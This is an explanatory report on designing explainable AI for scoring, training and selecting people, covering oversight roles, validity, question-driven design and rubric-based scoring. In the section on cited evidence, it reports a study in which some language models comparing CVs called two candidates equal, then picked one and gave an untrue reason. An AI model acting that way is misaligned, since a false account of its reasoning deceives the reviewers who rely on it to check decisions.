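# Human-centred design of explainable AI for assessing, training and selecting people

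## What these systems do and who answers for their outputs

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to judge how well people perform in assessment, training and selection. In assessment, a system scores a piece of work, such as a surgical resident's stitching. In training, it uses the score to advise the learner on what to practise next. In selection, it ranks or filters applicants. Numerous surveys have found that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

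Explainable AI is the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people. Human-centred design is the practice of building a tool around its users and their work. Both matter here because a person usually decides what to do with a score, and that person can correct only the errors they can see.

### From evidence to decision

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a hiring system as an example. Applicants record videos of themselves answering interview questions. One module transcribes the speech. Another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their answers, scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager then decides whom to invite to an in-person interview and may ignore the score.

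The whole chain consists of evidence (the video), features (the measurable quantities that software extracts from the evidence, here from the transcript), a score, a recommendation and a human decision. In this example the score is also the recommendation. Errors at one step carry into later steps, where they are harder to recognise. Poor audio produces a poor transcript, more so when the applicant's first language is not English, and a poor transcript can lower the score. The hiring manager then sees a low percentage, with no indication that the audio was poor.

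Assessing CVs involves more steps, because software first has to find the candidates. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) follows a fictional search for a senior retrieval engineer. The system turns the request into a list of requirements, retrieves a pool of CVs from a database, filters the pool, ranks the remaining candidates and then weighs each candidate's evidence against each requirement. A scanning error or an unusual job title can keep a qualified person out of the pool, and no later step can bring that person back. Filters can also misinterpret missing information. If a CV does not mention a work permit, the system should record "unknown" rather than "no", because the CV gives no evidence either way.

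Training systems may assess people from simulator recordings. Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues (2020), in *The Virtual Operative Assistant*, asked 50 people to remove a virtual brain tumour: 28 skilled participants (neurosurgeons, fellows and senior residents) and 22 novices (junior residents and medical students). From the simulator's recordings of movement and force, the team computed 270 metrics and kept the four that best separated the groups. The system gives a new trainee a percentage for "skilled" and for "novice", then feedback on each metric. It also requires a trainee who falls short on either of the two safety metrics to repeat the task. Human judgement came in earlier, when the team asked experienced neurosurgeons what to teach first. They chose safety, although the model gave most weight to a movement metric.

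### One chain, three uses

A hospital could use the same simulator score to plan a trainee's next session, certify a surgeon or choose among residency applicants, but a mistake would have different consequences in each case. Mirchi and colleagues tested their model on each participant in turn after training it on all the others. It classified every skilled participant correctly but misclassified 4 of the 22 novices as skilled.

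In training, such an error mostly affects the learner, who usually gets another attempt, and an instructor watching that attempt may notice the error within the hour. In a trial of the same system, Fazlollahi, Del Maestro and colleagues (2021) gave medical students five practice resections with feedback before a harder sixth (*Selected abstracts from the 2021 simulation summit*).

If a score is used to certify competence, an error in it affects patients, employers and anyone else who relies on the certificate. The error may go unnoticed until the person does real work. Someone who was wrongly failed can retake the test only if the rules of the body that runs it allow it.

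Mistakes are harder to correct in selection than in assessment or training. A wrong rejection harms the applicant and deprives the employer of a good hire, but the employer never sees how the rejected person would have performed. Zhao and Wei warn against recording such unobserved outcomes as failures. A rejected candidate can apply elsewhere, but the second employer may use the same software, in which case the candidate doesn't get a fresh assessment. Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* that one applicant alleges Workday's personnel software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. Workday calls the claims in the lawsuit false.

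### Who can change what

| Role | What this person sees | What this person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer: the recruiter, assessor or instructor | One output at a time, with its evidence | The result for that person, by accepting the output, overriding it or asking for more evidence |
| System owner: the person or team in charge of the system | Results over many cases | The model, its inputs and its thresholds; can also stop the system |
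| Compliance officer | Reports of possible unfairness or breaches of rules | Whether use may continue, and what the organisation must fix |
| Learner or candidate | Their own result, and an explanation if the organisation gives one | Their next performance, and any wrong or missing evidence |

An organisation can fill all these roles and still leave nobody with the power to fix the model. In the hiring example of Gaube and colleagues, the hiring manager can set the score aside and judge the applicant unaided. A technician watches for shifts in the ratings of different groups and can warn the others or stop the scoring module. A compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness, and can stop the module and suggest remedies. None of the three is listed as able to retrain the model, although the general framework assigns retraining to technical oversight. Someone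 has to be explicitly given that power, or the same fault will recur with the next applicant. Writing the roles down also exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

The system owner may work for another company, which leads to disputes over who answers for an output. Applicants are suing Workday over screening it carried out for other employers, and the company replies that its tools do not make hiring decisions. In June 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let most of the challenged claims go forward, according to Claims Journal, but she did not decide whether the software discriminated. European law pushes organisations to settle who is responsible in advance, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist question on whether the developer, the recruiter or somebody else is responsible for oversight.

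### Checking, evaluating and revising

For people in these roles to do their work, the design has to let them check a single output by tracing it back to its evidence, evaluate the system over many cases, and revise an output or the system that produced it.

*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) shows how checking can work, using a system built for interview answers. A language model labels the evidence on each of three criteria as positive, negative or insufficient and quotes the candidate's words. Ordinary text matching then checks that the quotation appears in the answer. Three confirmed positives lead to "advance", a single confirmed negative leads to "do not advance", and every other combination leads to "defer". A reviewer can trace any recommendation back to a sentence in seconds. The match proves only that the candidate said the words, so the reviewer still has to judge whether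 they support the label.

Evaluating a system across many cases reveals faults that don't show in any single one. Alsayed added a rule that the system defers unless three differently worded versions of the same answer all receive the same recommendation. Over 216 test answers, the rule held back 11 recommendations, ten of which had agreed with the reference judgements. Each deferral looks prudent on its own, but together they suggest that the rule mostly blocks sound recommendations. The answers were synthetic and the reference judgements came from an AI-assisted process, so the count illustrates the rule's downside but is weak evidence about accuracy in real hiring.

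People can revise a single result or the system that produced it, and correcting one result does not fix the system. A hiring manager who overrides a low score caused by a bad transcript helps one applicant. If transcripts are worse for a whole group, the manager also needs a way to report the pattern to the system owner, who can repair the transcription or stop using it.

### Construct, reliability and validity

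In testing theory, a construct is the quality that a score is meant to measure. For the surgical simulator, the construct is skill at removing a tumour, and for a technician's interview it might be knowledge of electrical faults.

Reliability is how closely a system's scores agree when it scores the same evidence more than once. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, describes it as stability over time. A system that gives the same recording 72 on Monday and 71 on Friday is scoring it reliably, but if the second score is 51, the scores should not be used to rank applicants.

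Validity is how far the evidence supports using a score for its stated purpose. Suppose a muffled recording earns 48 every time. The score is perfectly reliable, but an employer who uses it to judge job knowledge is partly judging the quality of the recording. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard name for this fault, construct-irrelevant variance, which means that the score depends on something other than the construct. Its counterpart is construct under-representation, where the score leaves out part of the construct. In the surgical system, for example, the instructions asked participants to remove the whole tumour, but the four metrics cover force, bleeding, the distance between the instruments and the acceleration of one of them. None measures how much tumour the participant removed. In principle, a trainee who barely touched the tumour could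 do well on all four, and Mirchi and colleagues themselves worry that trainees might learn to "cheat" the algorithm.

A score's validity depends on what it is used for. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes validation as a chain of inferences from a performance to a score, then to performance on similar tasks, then to performance in the real domain, and finally to a decision. The surgical study reports 92% accuracy in telling its two groups apart on one simulated task. That supports the early inferences and may be enough for choosing the next exercise, but letting someone operate on a patient would need evidence from the operating room.

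### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes how a system works in general, for instance which metrics count and how heavily, while a local explanation gives the reasons for one person's result. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott et al., 2021) reports research on simulated medical diagnosis in which local explanations improved people's immediate satisfaction, while global explanations affected their final judgements of how well they understood the system. A reviewer with one case open mainly needs local explanations, and a system owner mainly needs global ones.

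Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is one whose own calculation a person can read. The surgical system is of this type. It expresses each metric as a distance from the average of the training data (a z-score), multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "skilled". Here are the published weights applied to an invented trainee:

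| Metric | Weight | Trainee's z-score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum force with the left-over hand's instrument (the non-dominant hand) | −0.60 | +1.0 | −0.60 |
| Rate of bleeding | −0.51 | +0.5 | −0.26 |
| Distance between instrument tips | −1.49 | −1.5 | +2.24 |
| Acceleration of the same non-dominant instrument | −0.27 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The total is +1.38 before the model adds a constant. Unless that constant is strongly negative, the model classes the trainee as skilled despite pressing harder and causing more bleeding than average, because keeping the instruments close together made up for both. The table shows this trade-off, and requiring trainees to pass the safety metrics separately guards against it. The constant shifts the boundary between the classes but does not appear in the feedback on single metrics, so even here the learner does not see quite the whole calculation.

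Many models are too complex to read in this way. For these, a separate method can produce a post hoc explanation, which is made after the model has given its output, for example by erasing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. *Unveiling the Algorithm*, an article on explainable AI in surgery, describes such methods, which could attribute a poor suturing score to excessive wrist rotation. A post hoc explanation may be wrong about the model, a risk that does not arise when the reader has the calculation itself.

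A true explanation can still do harm if it makes people trust a bad output. Overreliance means following the system's output when it is wrong, and experiments with reviewers can measure how often this happens. Mueller and colleagues consider justified mistrust a success of explanation, just as justified trust is. They also note that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that more explanatory material may make them feel they understand more when they don't. For this reason, *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), a study of recruiting software, examined personnel managers' impressions of explanations separately from their objective understanding.

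### What human-centred design adds

Mueller and colleagues complain that developers of explainable AI often start with an untested idea of what makes a good explanation and end with an algorithm that implements it. In human-centred design, developers start from the decision a person has to make, and they count an explanation as good only if it improves that decision.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, express this standard mathematically. They specify the possible actions, the unknown facts that matter and the value of each action under each fact. A recruiter, for example, might have to invite or reject an applicant without knowing whether the applicant can do the job. The value of an explanation in use is the change it causes in the average quality of people's decisions.

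One of their proofs shows why explanations must be tested with people. A method computes an explanation from the evidence and the model's output, so the explanation cannot contain information about the applicant that those two lack. An ideal reasoner who already had both would gain nothing from it. Explanations can help only because real people miss things in the evidence, and it takes experiments to find out how much they miss. Results so far give no reason to presume that explanations help. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Roughly half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve decision quality. Because this result is an average over many different tasks, a particular explanation could still help with a particular decision.

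The standard changes what a designer builds. A ranked list of influential words would be of little use to the hiring manager with the muffled recording. In Gaube and colleagues' example, the manager's tool warns of poor audio and high transcription error, which gives the manager a reason to set the score aside and listen to the recording.

Candidates also have decisions to make, such as how to prepare for the next application. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When You Reject People, Tell Them Why* observes that they can learn nothing from the result unless they know in what way they did well or badly. The article lists eye contact and fidgeting among the possible reasons. A candidate given that explanation could practise a steady gaze without getting any better at the job, while a system owner would have grounds to ask whether eye contact should be part of the score at all.

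## Finding out what each user needs to know

A recruiter deciding whom to invite and an applicant preparing for the next attempt need different information about the same score. A design team has to find out what each person needs before it chooses a model, because the model limits which explanations are possible later. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital project that had already chosen a neural network because it performed better, so the team could only use post hoc explanations. A project at an earlier stage could still have considered a simpler model that doctors could understand directly.

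### Four activities, repeated

The general procedure comes from an international standard, ISO 9241-210. Its full title begins ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, confirmed it as current in 2025. It sets out four activities:

1. Understand the context of use, meaning the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings. For interview screening, the team could watch recruiters work through a batch of applications and write down how they decide now.
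2. Specify the user requirements. The team turns what it saw into statements it can check later, such as "a recruiter can tell at a glance whether a poor recording affected the score".
3. Produce design solutions, from rough sketches to working prototypes.
4. Evaluate the designs against the requirements, and keep monitoring after launch.

Teams repeat this sequence several times. ISO observes that many needs emerge only during development, because people express them better when they have a possible solution in front of them. A recruiter may not think to ask for the transcript until a prototype shows a score without one.

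The standard also extends consultation to people who do not use the system. A job applicant may never use the software into which a recruiter enters their CV, but is still a stakeholder, someone with a right or interest in the system. This is why ISO prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred".

The standard covers interactive products of every kind, from websites to vending machines, and does not supply detailed methods. A newer specification, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), deals specifically with stakeholders' aims for explainability.

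### Starting from people's questions

In question-driven design, a method that Liao and colleagues developed at IBM, designers treat a need for explanation as a question that someone wants answered. They first agree with users on what the AI is supposed to do. Then they ask what questions the AI would have to answer to be useful and trustworthy. For each question, they ask users why they would ask it and what a good answer would look like.

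Next they sort the questions into types and decide which types matter most. They sort the reasons for asking separately, since two people can ask the same question for different purposes. Designers and engineers then match each type of question to a technique that can answer it. Finally they build a prototype, test it against the reasons people gave, and revise it.

For systems that make predictions, Liao and colleagues distinguish nine types of question. The examples here apply them to an interview score.

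| Type | Example | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| How, overall | How does the system score people? | The main features or rules |
| Why | Why did this applicant get 48? | The features that drove this score, or similar applicants with the same result |
| Why not | Why not 70? | What kept the score from the other result |
| How to be that | What would raise it to 70? | Changes that would alter the result |
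| How to still be this | What could change and leave the result as it is? | The range within which the result holds |
| What if | What if the answer had been shorter? | The score recalculated with that change |
| Performance | How often is it wrong, and for whom? | Accuracy, uncertainty and known limits |
| Data | Whose interviews did it learn from? | The source, size and coverage of the training data |
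| Output | What does 48 mean? | The scope of the score and advice on using it |

An answer to the question "how to be that" is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the output to change.

In the hospital project, the system predicted which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned admission. Interviews with nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, and six asked how to lower the risk. Five asked about the training data, which surprised the team. Four asked about performance. They wanted to know which patients the system would get wrong, and nobody mentioned a standard accuracy measure.

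The clinicians' reasons for asking their questions proved as useful as the questions themselves. They had said they wanted help choosing the next step in a patient's care. The first prototype listed the factors that would most reduce the predicted risk if they changed, but some of these, such as a past emergency visit, could not be changed. Engineers then restricted the method to changeable factors, and designers linked these to practical help, such as a vaccine order or a stop-smoking programme. Liao and colleagues keep the final system and the last round of user research confidential, so the case illustrates the method but does not show that it improved decisions.

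Teams with little access to users can work from a checklist of questions instead. Liao's group compiled one for an earlier study, *Questioning the AI* (2020), starting from a review of existing explanation techniques and writing questions to fit them. This keeps the list practical, but it can miss needs that no current technique meets.

### The decision to invite an applicant

Take the video-interview system from the previous section, with a recruiter deciding whom to invite to an interview in person. A first list of questions might look like this, for interviews with real users to correct:

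| User | Question | Information that answers it | Action it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Why did this applicant get 48? | The score on each criterion, with the words behind it | Accept or override the score |
| Recruiter | Can I rely on this score? | Audio quality, transcription errors, uncertainty | Listen to the recording, or ask for a new one |
| Applicant | What did you use about me? | The transcript and a list of other evidence | Correct an error or supply what is missing |
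| Applicant | What would have got me invited? | The criteria not met, limited to things a person can change | Prepare for the next application, or ask for a review |
| System owner | What drives scores in general? | The weight of each feature over all applicants | Remove a feature that has nothing to do with the job |
| System owner | Where does the system fail? | Errors and overrides, sorted by type of case | Retrain the model, move the threshold or stop the system |
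| Compliance officer | Does it favour some groups? | Selection rates and the adverse impact ratio | Suspend use and require a repair |
| Compliance officer | Who decided, and on what basis? | A record of scores, overrides and reasons | Investigate a complaint |

The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 30% of one group and 50% of another get invitations in the system owner's data, the ratio is 0.6.

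The last column helps to keep the list short. Guo and colleagues measure an explanation by how much it changes people's decisions, so designers can leave out information that a given user would not act on. The column also separates questions that sound alike. A recruiter who asks "why" is deciding whether to believe the score and needs to see the evidence. An applicant may ask the same question to decide what to practise, and would get little help from a ranking of features that includes the length of the recording.

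Purchased software may not provide the information needed to answer the questions in the lower half of the table. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) audited eight automated machine learning tools, which build and tune models for people without data science training. Narayanan simulated a business user trying to find bias, correct it and produce a compliance report, and also ran the tools on hiring data. Most tools gave users no meaningful way to override or adjust fairness settings, and most showed final fairness figures without explaining what had caused them. Very few displayed a comparison of results across groups, and few could monitor bias after launch.

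The audit simulated its users, so it is better evidence of what the tools lack than of what human resources staff would do with the missing features. It is still a good reason to write the table before buying, because an employer can then check each product against it rather than discover after the purchase that the compliance officer cannot get an answer.

### What recruiters, candidates and companies asked for

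Researchers at Maastricht University have tried this kind of inquiry with software that matches people to jobs. In *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) interviewed two candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives, who helped shape the explanations. Each participant saw the reasons for a match as a text, as a bar chart of what mattered most, and as a graph linking the candidate to the vacancy through related jobs. Schellingerhout (2024) names the same three groups as the main parties in a research plan, *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*.

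Candidates wanted a short text with salary, travel distance and minimum requirements easy to find. Recruiters also preferred text, with possible deal-breakers first, but liked having a longer version too because it gave them something to talk about when persuading a candidate or a company. The company representatives chose the graph, which let them see the connections at a glance. Nobody found the bar chart very useful, although developers often use that format.

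The researchers also tested their interview questions, and two of their additions are worth copying. Participants could often name the most important feature without following the whole argument, so the guide now asks people to put the explanation into their own words. Some found an explanation sensible but said they would carry on working in their own way, so the guide also asks how they would use the explanation in their daily work. The study had only two people in each group, so its questions are more useful than any conclusions it offers about what recruiters in general want.

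### Where the needs conflict

ISO includes resolving trade-offs in the work of specifying requirements, and hiring involves several. For example, the recruiters want talking points, but a text written to promote a match is likely to play down the reasons against it, which the company needs to know.

Schellingerhout and colleagues note that a fact relevant to an explanation may also be confidential to one of the parties. A software company may regard its feature weights as a trade secret, and an employer may not want applicants to know how much it would pay. One solution is to give different people different levels of detail. The applicant could see their own transcript and the result on each criterion, while the compliance officer inspects the weights under a confidentiality agreement. This makes the system harder to build, but if the vendor shows the weights to nobody outside the company,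 the employer cannot check whether an irrelevant feature determines who gets invited.

Openness may also help applicants to game the system. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 US recruiting professionals who use generative AI, which writes text and summaries on request. Recruiters described applicants giving such a tool a job advertisement and having it rewrite their CV to match. Some recruiters now treat a perfect match as a warning sign and rely on gut instinct instead, which has its own biases.

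The harm from telling applicants how they are scored depends on what the score measures. If a system rewards CVs that repeat phrases from the job advertisement, the score becomes worthless once applicants know this, but it was already a poor measure of ability. If the criterion is "explains the fault clearly" and applicants have to explain an unfamiliar fault live, knowing the criterion mostly helps them practise the skill being assessed. An employer can publish that criterion and keep the fault secret until the day.

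### What recruiters may not think to ask

Surati and colleagues mainly studied control, and their findings reveal a gap in any method that begins with users' own questions. Between September and December 2025, they interviewed recruiters in eight industries for about an hour each and asked them to reconstruct their most recent hire. The participants overwhelmingly felt that they alone made the hiring decisions, and many described the AI as doing low-level work.

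Yet the same people described AI tools writing the job descriptions, the interview questions and the rubrics for judging answers, then summarising what candidates said. One recruiter put AI summaries into the file for the hiring manager, and said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts. When a screening bot approved 15% of applicants, another recruiter passed them on "almost blindly", but still felt in control because she was the responsible person. A recruitment director found that his team had used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it, and that nobody had noticed that the seventh item did not belong there.

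Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" for this reason. The evidence is people's recollections, and only 19 of the 560 people the researchers approached on LinkedIn took part. Three more participants came through personal contacts and referrals. The study did not compare hires made with and without AI, so it cannot measure how often an AI-written rubric changed who got the job. But it shows how a recruiter can sincerely report being in control while choosing among candidates whom software has already filtered using criteria that software wrote.

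Design teams therefore need to ask more in interviews than "what would you like to know about the score?" A recruiter who thinks of the software as a note-taker has little reason to ask what the notes left out. Asking people to go through their last hire step by step, as Surati and colleagues did, can show which documents the software wrote and who checked them. The team then adds two questions to the recruiter's part of the table: who approved this criterion, and what did the candidate say that is missing from the summary?

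### Preferences and decisions

People may also ask for explanations that don't help them decide. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2024) tested this in *Creating Healthy Friction* with ten candidates, ten recruiters and ten company representatives. Each person chose the best match from a list of five twice, once with the model's real explanations and once with explanations in which the researchers had randomly shuffled the importance of the reasons. The order of the two rounds varied from person to person.

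| Average over all 30 people | Shuffled explanations | Real explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the choice (0 to 3) | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Time to decide (seconds) | 366 | 330 |
| Helped me understand the recommendation (1 to 10) | 7.12 | 7.43 |
| Trust in the recommendation (1 to 10) | 6.36 | 6.65 |

Within each group, none of these differences was statistically significant. The test was unlikely to detect a benefit from real explanations, so this result does not show that they are useless. Participants saw the same five options in both rounds, and only seven of the 30 changed their choice. The shuffled texts also contained the same facts as the real ones, and only the stated importance of those facts differed.

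People rated the shuffled explanations about 7 out of 10 for understanding, although these were wrong about how much each reason had counted. Many people picked out facts, such as relevant work experience, and weighed these for themselves. Some described work experience as the model's main argument when the shuffled explanation gave it less than average importance. A team that had asked only for ratings would have concluded that both versions worked well.

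Most people preferred text, the format in which false explanations were hardest to spot. Candidates and recruiters again favoured it, while company representatives were again the most positive about graphs. In the text, real and shuffled explanations differed only in phrases such as "somewhat important" and "very important", which readers often missed. The difference was easier to see in the charts and graphs.

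Schellingerhout and colleagues recommend listing the strengths and weaknesses of each match, instead of arguing for the model's choice, so that people can make up their own minds. They also suggest highlighting relevant passages in the CV and letting users choose which to consider. Both ideas are plausible, but they come from the same interviews and need the same kind of test. A fairer test would give each person new applicants in the second round and make the false explanation differ from the real one in facts as well as emphasis.

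Preferences still matter because an explanation that nobody reads cannot help. Three of the 30 participants never looked at the charts or graphs. A team can reasonably let recruiters choose between text and pictures if it then checks whether those who chose text can tell a strong reason from a weak one.

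## Building a score from criteria that a reviewer can inspect

A recruiter who asks why an applicant got 48 needs to see the score on each criterion and the words it was based on. Designers can supply these only if they built the overall score from criteria. That work starts with the job, before anyone chooses a model, and depends mostly on people who know the job.

### From the job to the rubric

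A job analysis is a study of what people in a job do and what they must know to do it well. For example, an analyst might watch maintenance technicians at work, interview them and their supervisors, list their tasks, and ask how often each task comes up and how much damage a mistake does. A task analysis does the same for a single procedure, such as closing a wound.

Public data can provide a first draft of the criteria. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) builds rubrics for 17 occupations from O\*NET, a US database of the skills, knowledge and core tasks of each occupation. A general entry for technicians will not mention the particular machines an employer owns, so people who do the job still have to correct the draft.

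In 2023, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the US professional body for psychologists who study work, published guidance on AI-based assessments for employee selection. Under this guidance, content and scoring should relate clearly to the job, scores should be fair and consistent and predict performance, and developers should document their decisions. A job analysis provides the evidence that the content relates to the job.

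The team then decides which construct to measure and what to leave out. For example, two prompts for scoring school essays with language models differ in how they handle language errors. The prompt in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) treats them as one feature among several. The prompt in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) excludes spelling and grammar errors. Either choice is defensible, but the same essay could earn different scores because the prompts measure different things.

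In evidence-centred design, the method behind the first prompt, designers must write down the construct, the observable evidence for it, and the rule that turns evidence into a score. This makes shortcuts, such as rewarding length, easier to spot. The prompt explicitly excludes length as a criterion, so a longer essay scores higher only if the extra text adds evidence that the rubric describes.

Each criterion also needs anchors, which describe or illustrate what earns each score. Descriptions alone rarely settle every case, so in the essay programme behind the second prompt, a committee of expert readers picks several papers for each score point to show the range of writing that deserves it. An employer could do the same with past interview answers.

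Developing these criteria can take a long time. For *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) worked with the admissions staff of a master's programme in public policy, starting from the scoring guide that the officers already used. They watched the officers make decisions, and whenever a preliminary model disagreed sharply with an officer, they looked for information the rubric had missed. They ended up with 396 features, 335 of them from transcripts.

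### Weights, a cut-off and a correction

The simplest way to combine criteria is an additive model, a weighted sum like the one in the surgical trainer. Suppose a panel of experienced technicians chooses four criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, and weights each by how much it matters in the job.

To set a cut-off, the panel describes a candidate who would only just deserve an interview. They settle on scores of 4, 4, 3 and 2, which give a total of 3.6. The system then scores an applicant:

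| Criterion | Weight | System's score | Contribution | Contribution after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the fault | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Explains the fault clearly | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Keeps accurate records | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Knows this type of equipment | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | | | **3.7** | **3.3** |

The applicant's total score of 3.7 is high enough for an interview. A reviewer checks the evidence for the 5 in record-keeping and finds that it rests on the CV's neat headings and consistent layout. The anchor for a 5 requires records that other people relied on, such as a log that let the next shift trace a recurring fault. The CV mentions a job that included routine record-keeping, which meets the anchor for a 3. The reviewer corrects the 5 to a 3. Because the criterion has a weight of 0.2, the total falls by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to 3.3, which is below the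 cut-off.

Correcting only this applicant's score is unfair if other applicants keep their points for neat layout just because nobody opened their files. The system owner should therefore rescore the whole batch before the employer rejects anyone.

The applicant in the example was only 0.1 above the cut-off. If each criterion score is typically off by half a point, with independent errors, the total is typically off by 0.5 × √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.27. Totals between roughly 3.3 and 3.9 would then be too close to the cut-off to decide on the score alone, and a design could send everyone in that range to a reviewer.

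A criterion's weight doesn't always show how much it affects the ranking. If every applicant gets a 4 for finding the fault, that criterion adds 1.6 to every total and changes nobody's rank, despite having the largest weight. The panel can set a minimum score for any criterion where a weakness would be dangerous, as the designers of the surgical trainer did for safety.

### Three ways to get the criterion scores

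The weighted sum needs criterion scores from somewhere. People can supply them, or software can measure them directly, as the surgical simulator measures force. For text, designers have two main alternatives:

| Design | What a reviewer can read | What stays hidden | Effect of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model on measured or human-scored criteria | The whole calculation | How a human scorer reached a criterion score | The total changes by the weight times the correction |
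| Concept bottleneck model | The criterion scores and, if the last step is simple, how they produce the grade | How a neural network got from the text to each criterion score | The model recalculates the grade from the new scores |
| Language model that scores each criterion and cites evidence | The criterion scores and the passages cited | Why the model gave a passage that score | Depends on how the designers combine the scores |

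A concept bottleneck model is a neural network whose final output depends only on a small set of named, human-readable scores. *EssayCBM* (Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses one to grade essays. A network predicts eight scores from the essay, including thesis clarity, use of evidence and grammar, and a second step computes the grade from those scores only. An instructor who disagrees with the score for evidence can change it and immediately get a new grade, without rerunning the network on the essay.

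Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REC-CBM*, tested whether the criterion scores in such a model determine the grade. They replaced some of these scores with wrong or random ones, and accuracy fell by 30 to 45 percentage points when they replaced the most. Replacing them with the correct scores left accuracy the same or improved it slightly. An instructor can therefore change the grade by changing the criterion scores, but correcting those scores did little to bring grades closer to those of human graders.

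Their model also adjusts the criterion scores for likely errors before computing the grade, and related criteria can influence each other's adjusted scores. This makes corrections harder to follow, because when an instructor lowers one score, the adjusted values of others may change too. The adjustment may improve accuracy, but a designer who wants the simple arithmetic of the technician example should leave it out or show the adjusted values next to the originals.

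Language models can score criteria without task-specific training. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) first turn a rubric into a checklist and lock it, so that every text is scored on the same items. The model marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence that a program checks against the text where possible. For example, four items marked 2, 1, 1 and 0 earn 4 of 8 possible points, which corresponds to 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

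Hong and colleagues' method gave good results on most tasks. They measured its agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. When GPT-4o scored argumentative essays, the method reached 0.71, compared with 0.44 when the model gave one overall score and 0.49 when it scored traits separately. But when the small model Llama 3.1 8B judged summaries, the method reached only 0.21, while a simpler checklist method reached 0.26.

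As a last step, Hong and colleagues used 200 human-scored examples to fit a formula containing squares and products of the trait scores, then matched the results to the spread of human scores. The competing methods had no such step in the main comparison. It accounts for part of the gains, though further tests indicated that it does not explain all of them. A reviewer can inspect the checklist but cannot calculate the final score by hand. An employer could keep the checklist and replace the formula with fixed weights, but the scores would probably agree less with those of human scorers.

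Cited evidence is more useful than a model's own account of its reasons, because a reviewer can check a quotation against the CV. The model's account is a post hoc explanation and needs separate tests. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, asked language models to compare pairs of CVs. Some models described two candidates as equally qualified, then chose one and gave an untrue reason, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

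### Single criteria are less reliable than totals

Splitting a score into criteria lets a reviewer find errors, but the criterion scores may be less reliable than the total. When readers judged Korean essays in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for the total score but 0.41 for creativity of content and 0.23 for natural Korean phrasing. Errors on single criteria partly cancel in a total, so readers can agree well on the total while hardly agreeing on some of the criteria.

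Language models have similar trouble. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), agreement with human raters was 0.60 for a single overall score on one set of essays and about 0.39 to 0.46 for separate traits on another. Because the essays differed, the gap can't be attributed to splitting the score alone. The model's scores were also closer together than the human raters' scores, which makes it harder to tell very strong work from very weak work.

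If two trained assessors would give the same answer a 2 and a 4 for "explains the fault clearly", a reviewer who changes a 4 to a 2 may just be replacing one opinion with another. Before launch, the team should have several assessors score the same answers independently and measure their agreement on each criterion. Criteria with poor agreement need better anchors or should be dropped.

Scoring each criterion separately can still show what a rubric rewards. In the Korean study, language models' essays scored 18.35 points higher than students' essays. Two formal criteria on which scores were close to the maximum accounted for 44.7% of that gap. Someone who saw only the totals might have concluded that the models were better on every criterion.

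### Success is seen only for people who were selected

Suppose an employer wants to check its scores against how well people do the job. It hires the 40 of 200 applicants who reach the cut-off, and a year later it has performance ratings for those 40 but none for the other 160. It can count the hires who performed poorly, but not the rejected applicants who would have done well, so it cannot tell whether the cut-off was too high.

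The 40 ratings can also make useful criteria look irrelevant. Suppose two criteria matter equally for the job, and everyone in a group of hires has a combined score of exactly 8. Some scored 5 and 3, others 4 and 4 or 3 and 5. They perform about equally well, so within this group neither criterion seems to predict performance. An analyst who looked only at these hires might drop both criteria, although both had helped to keep weaker applicants out.

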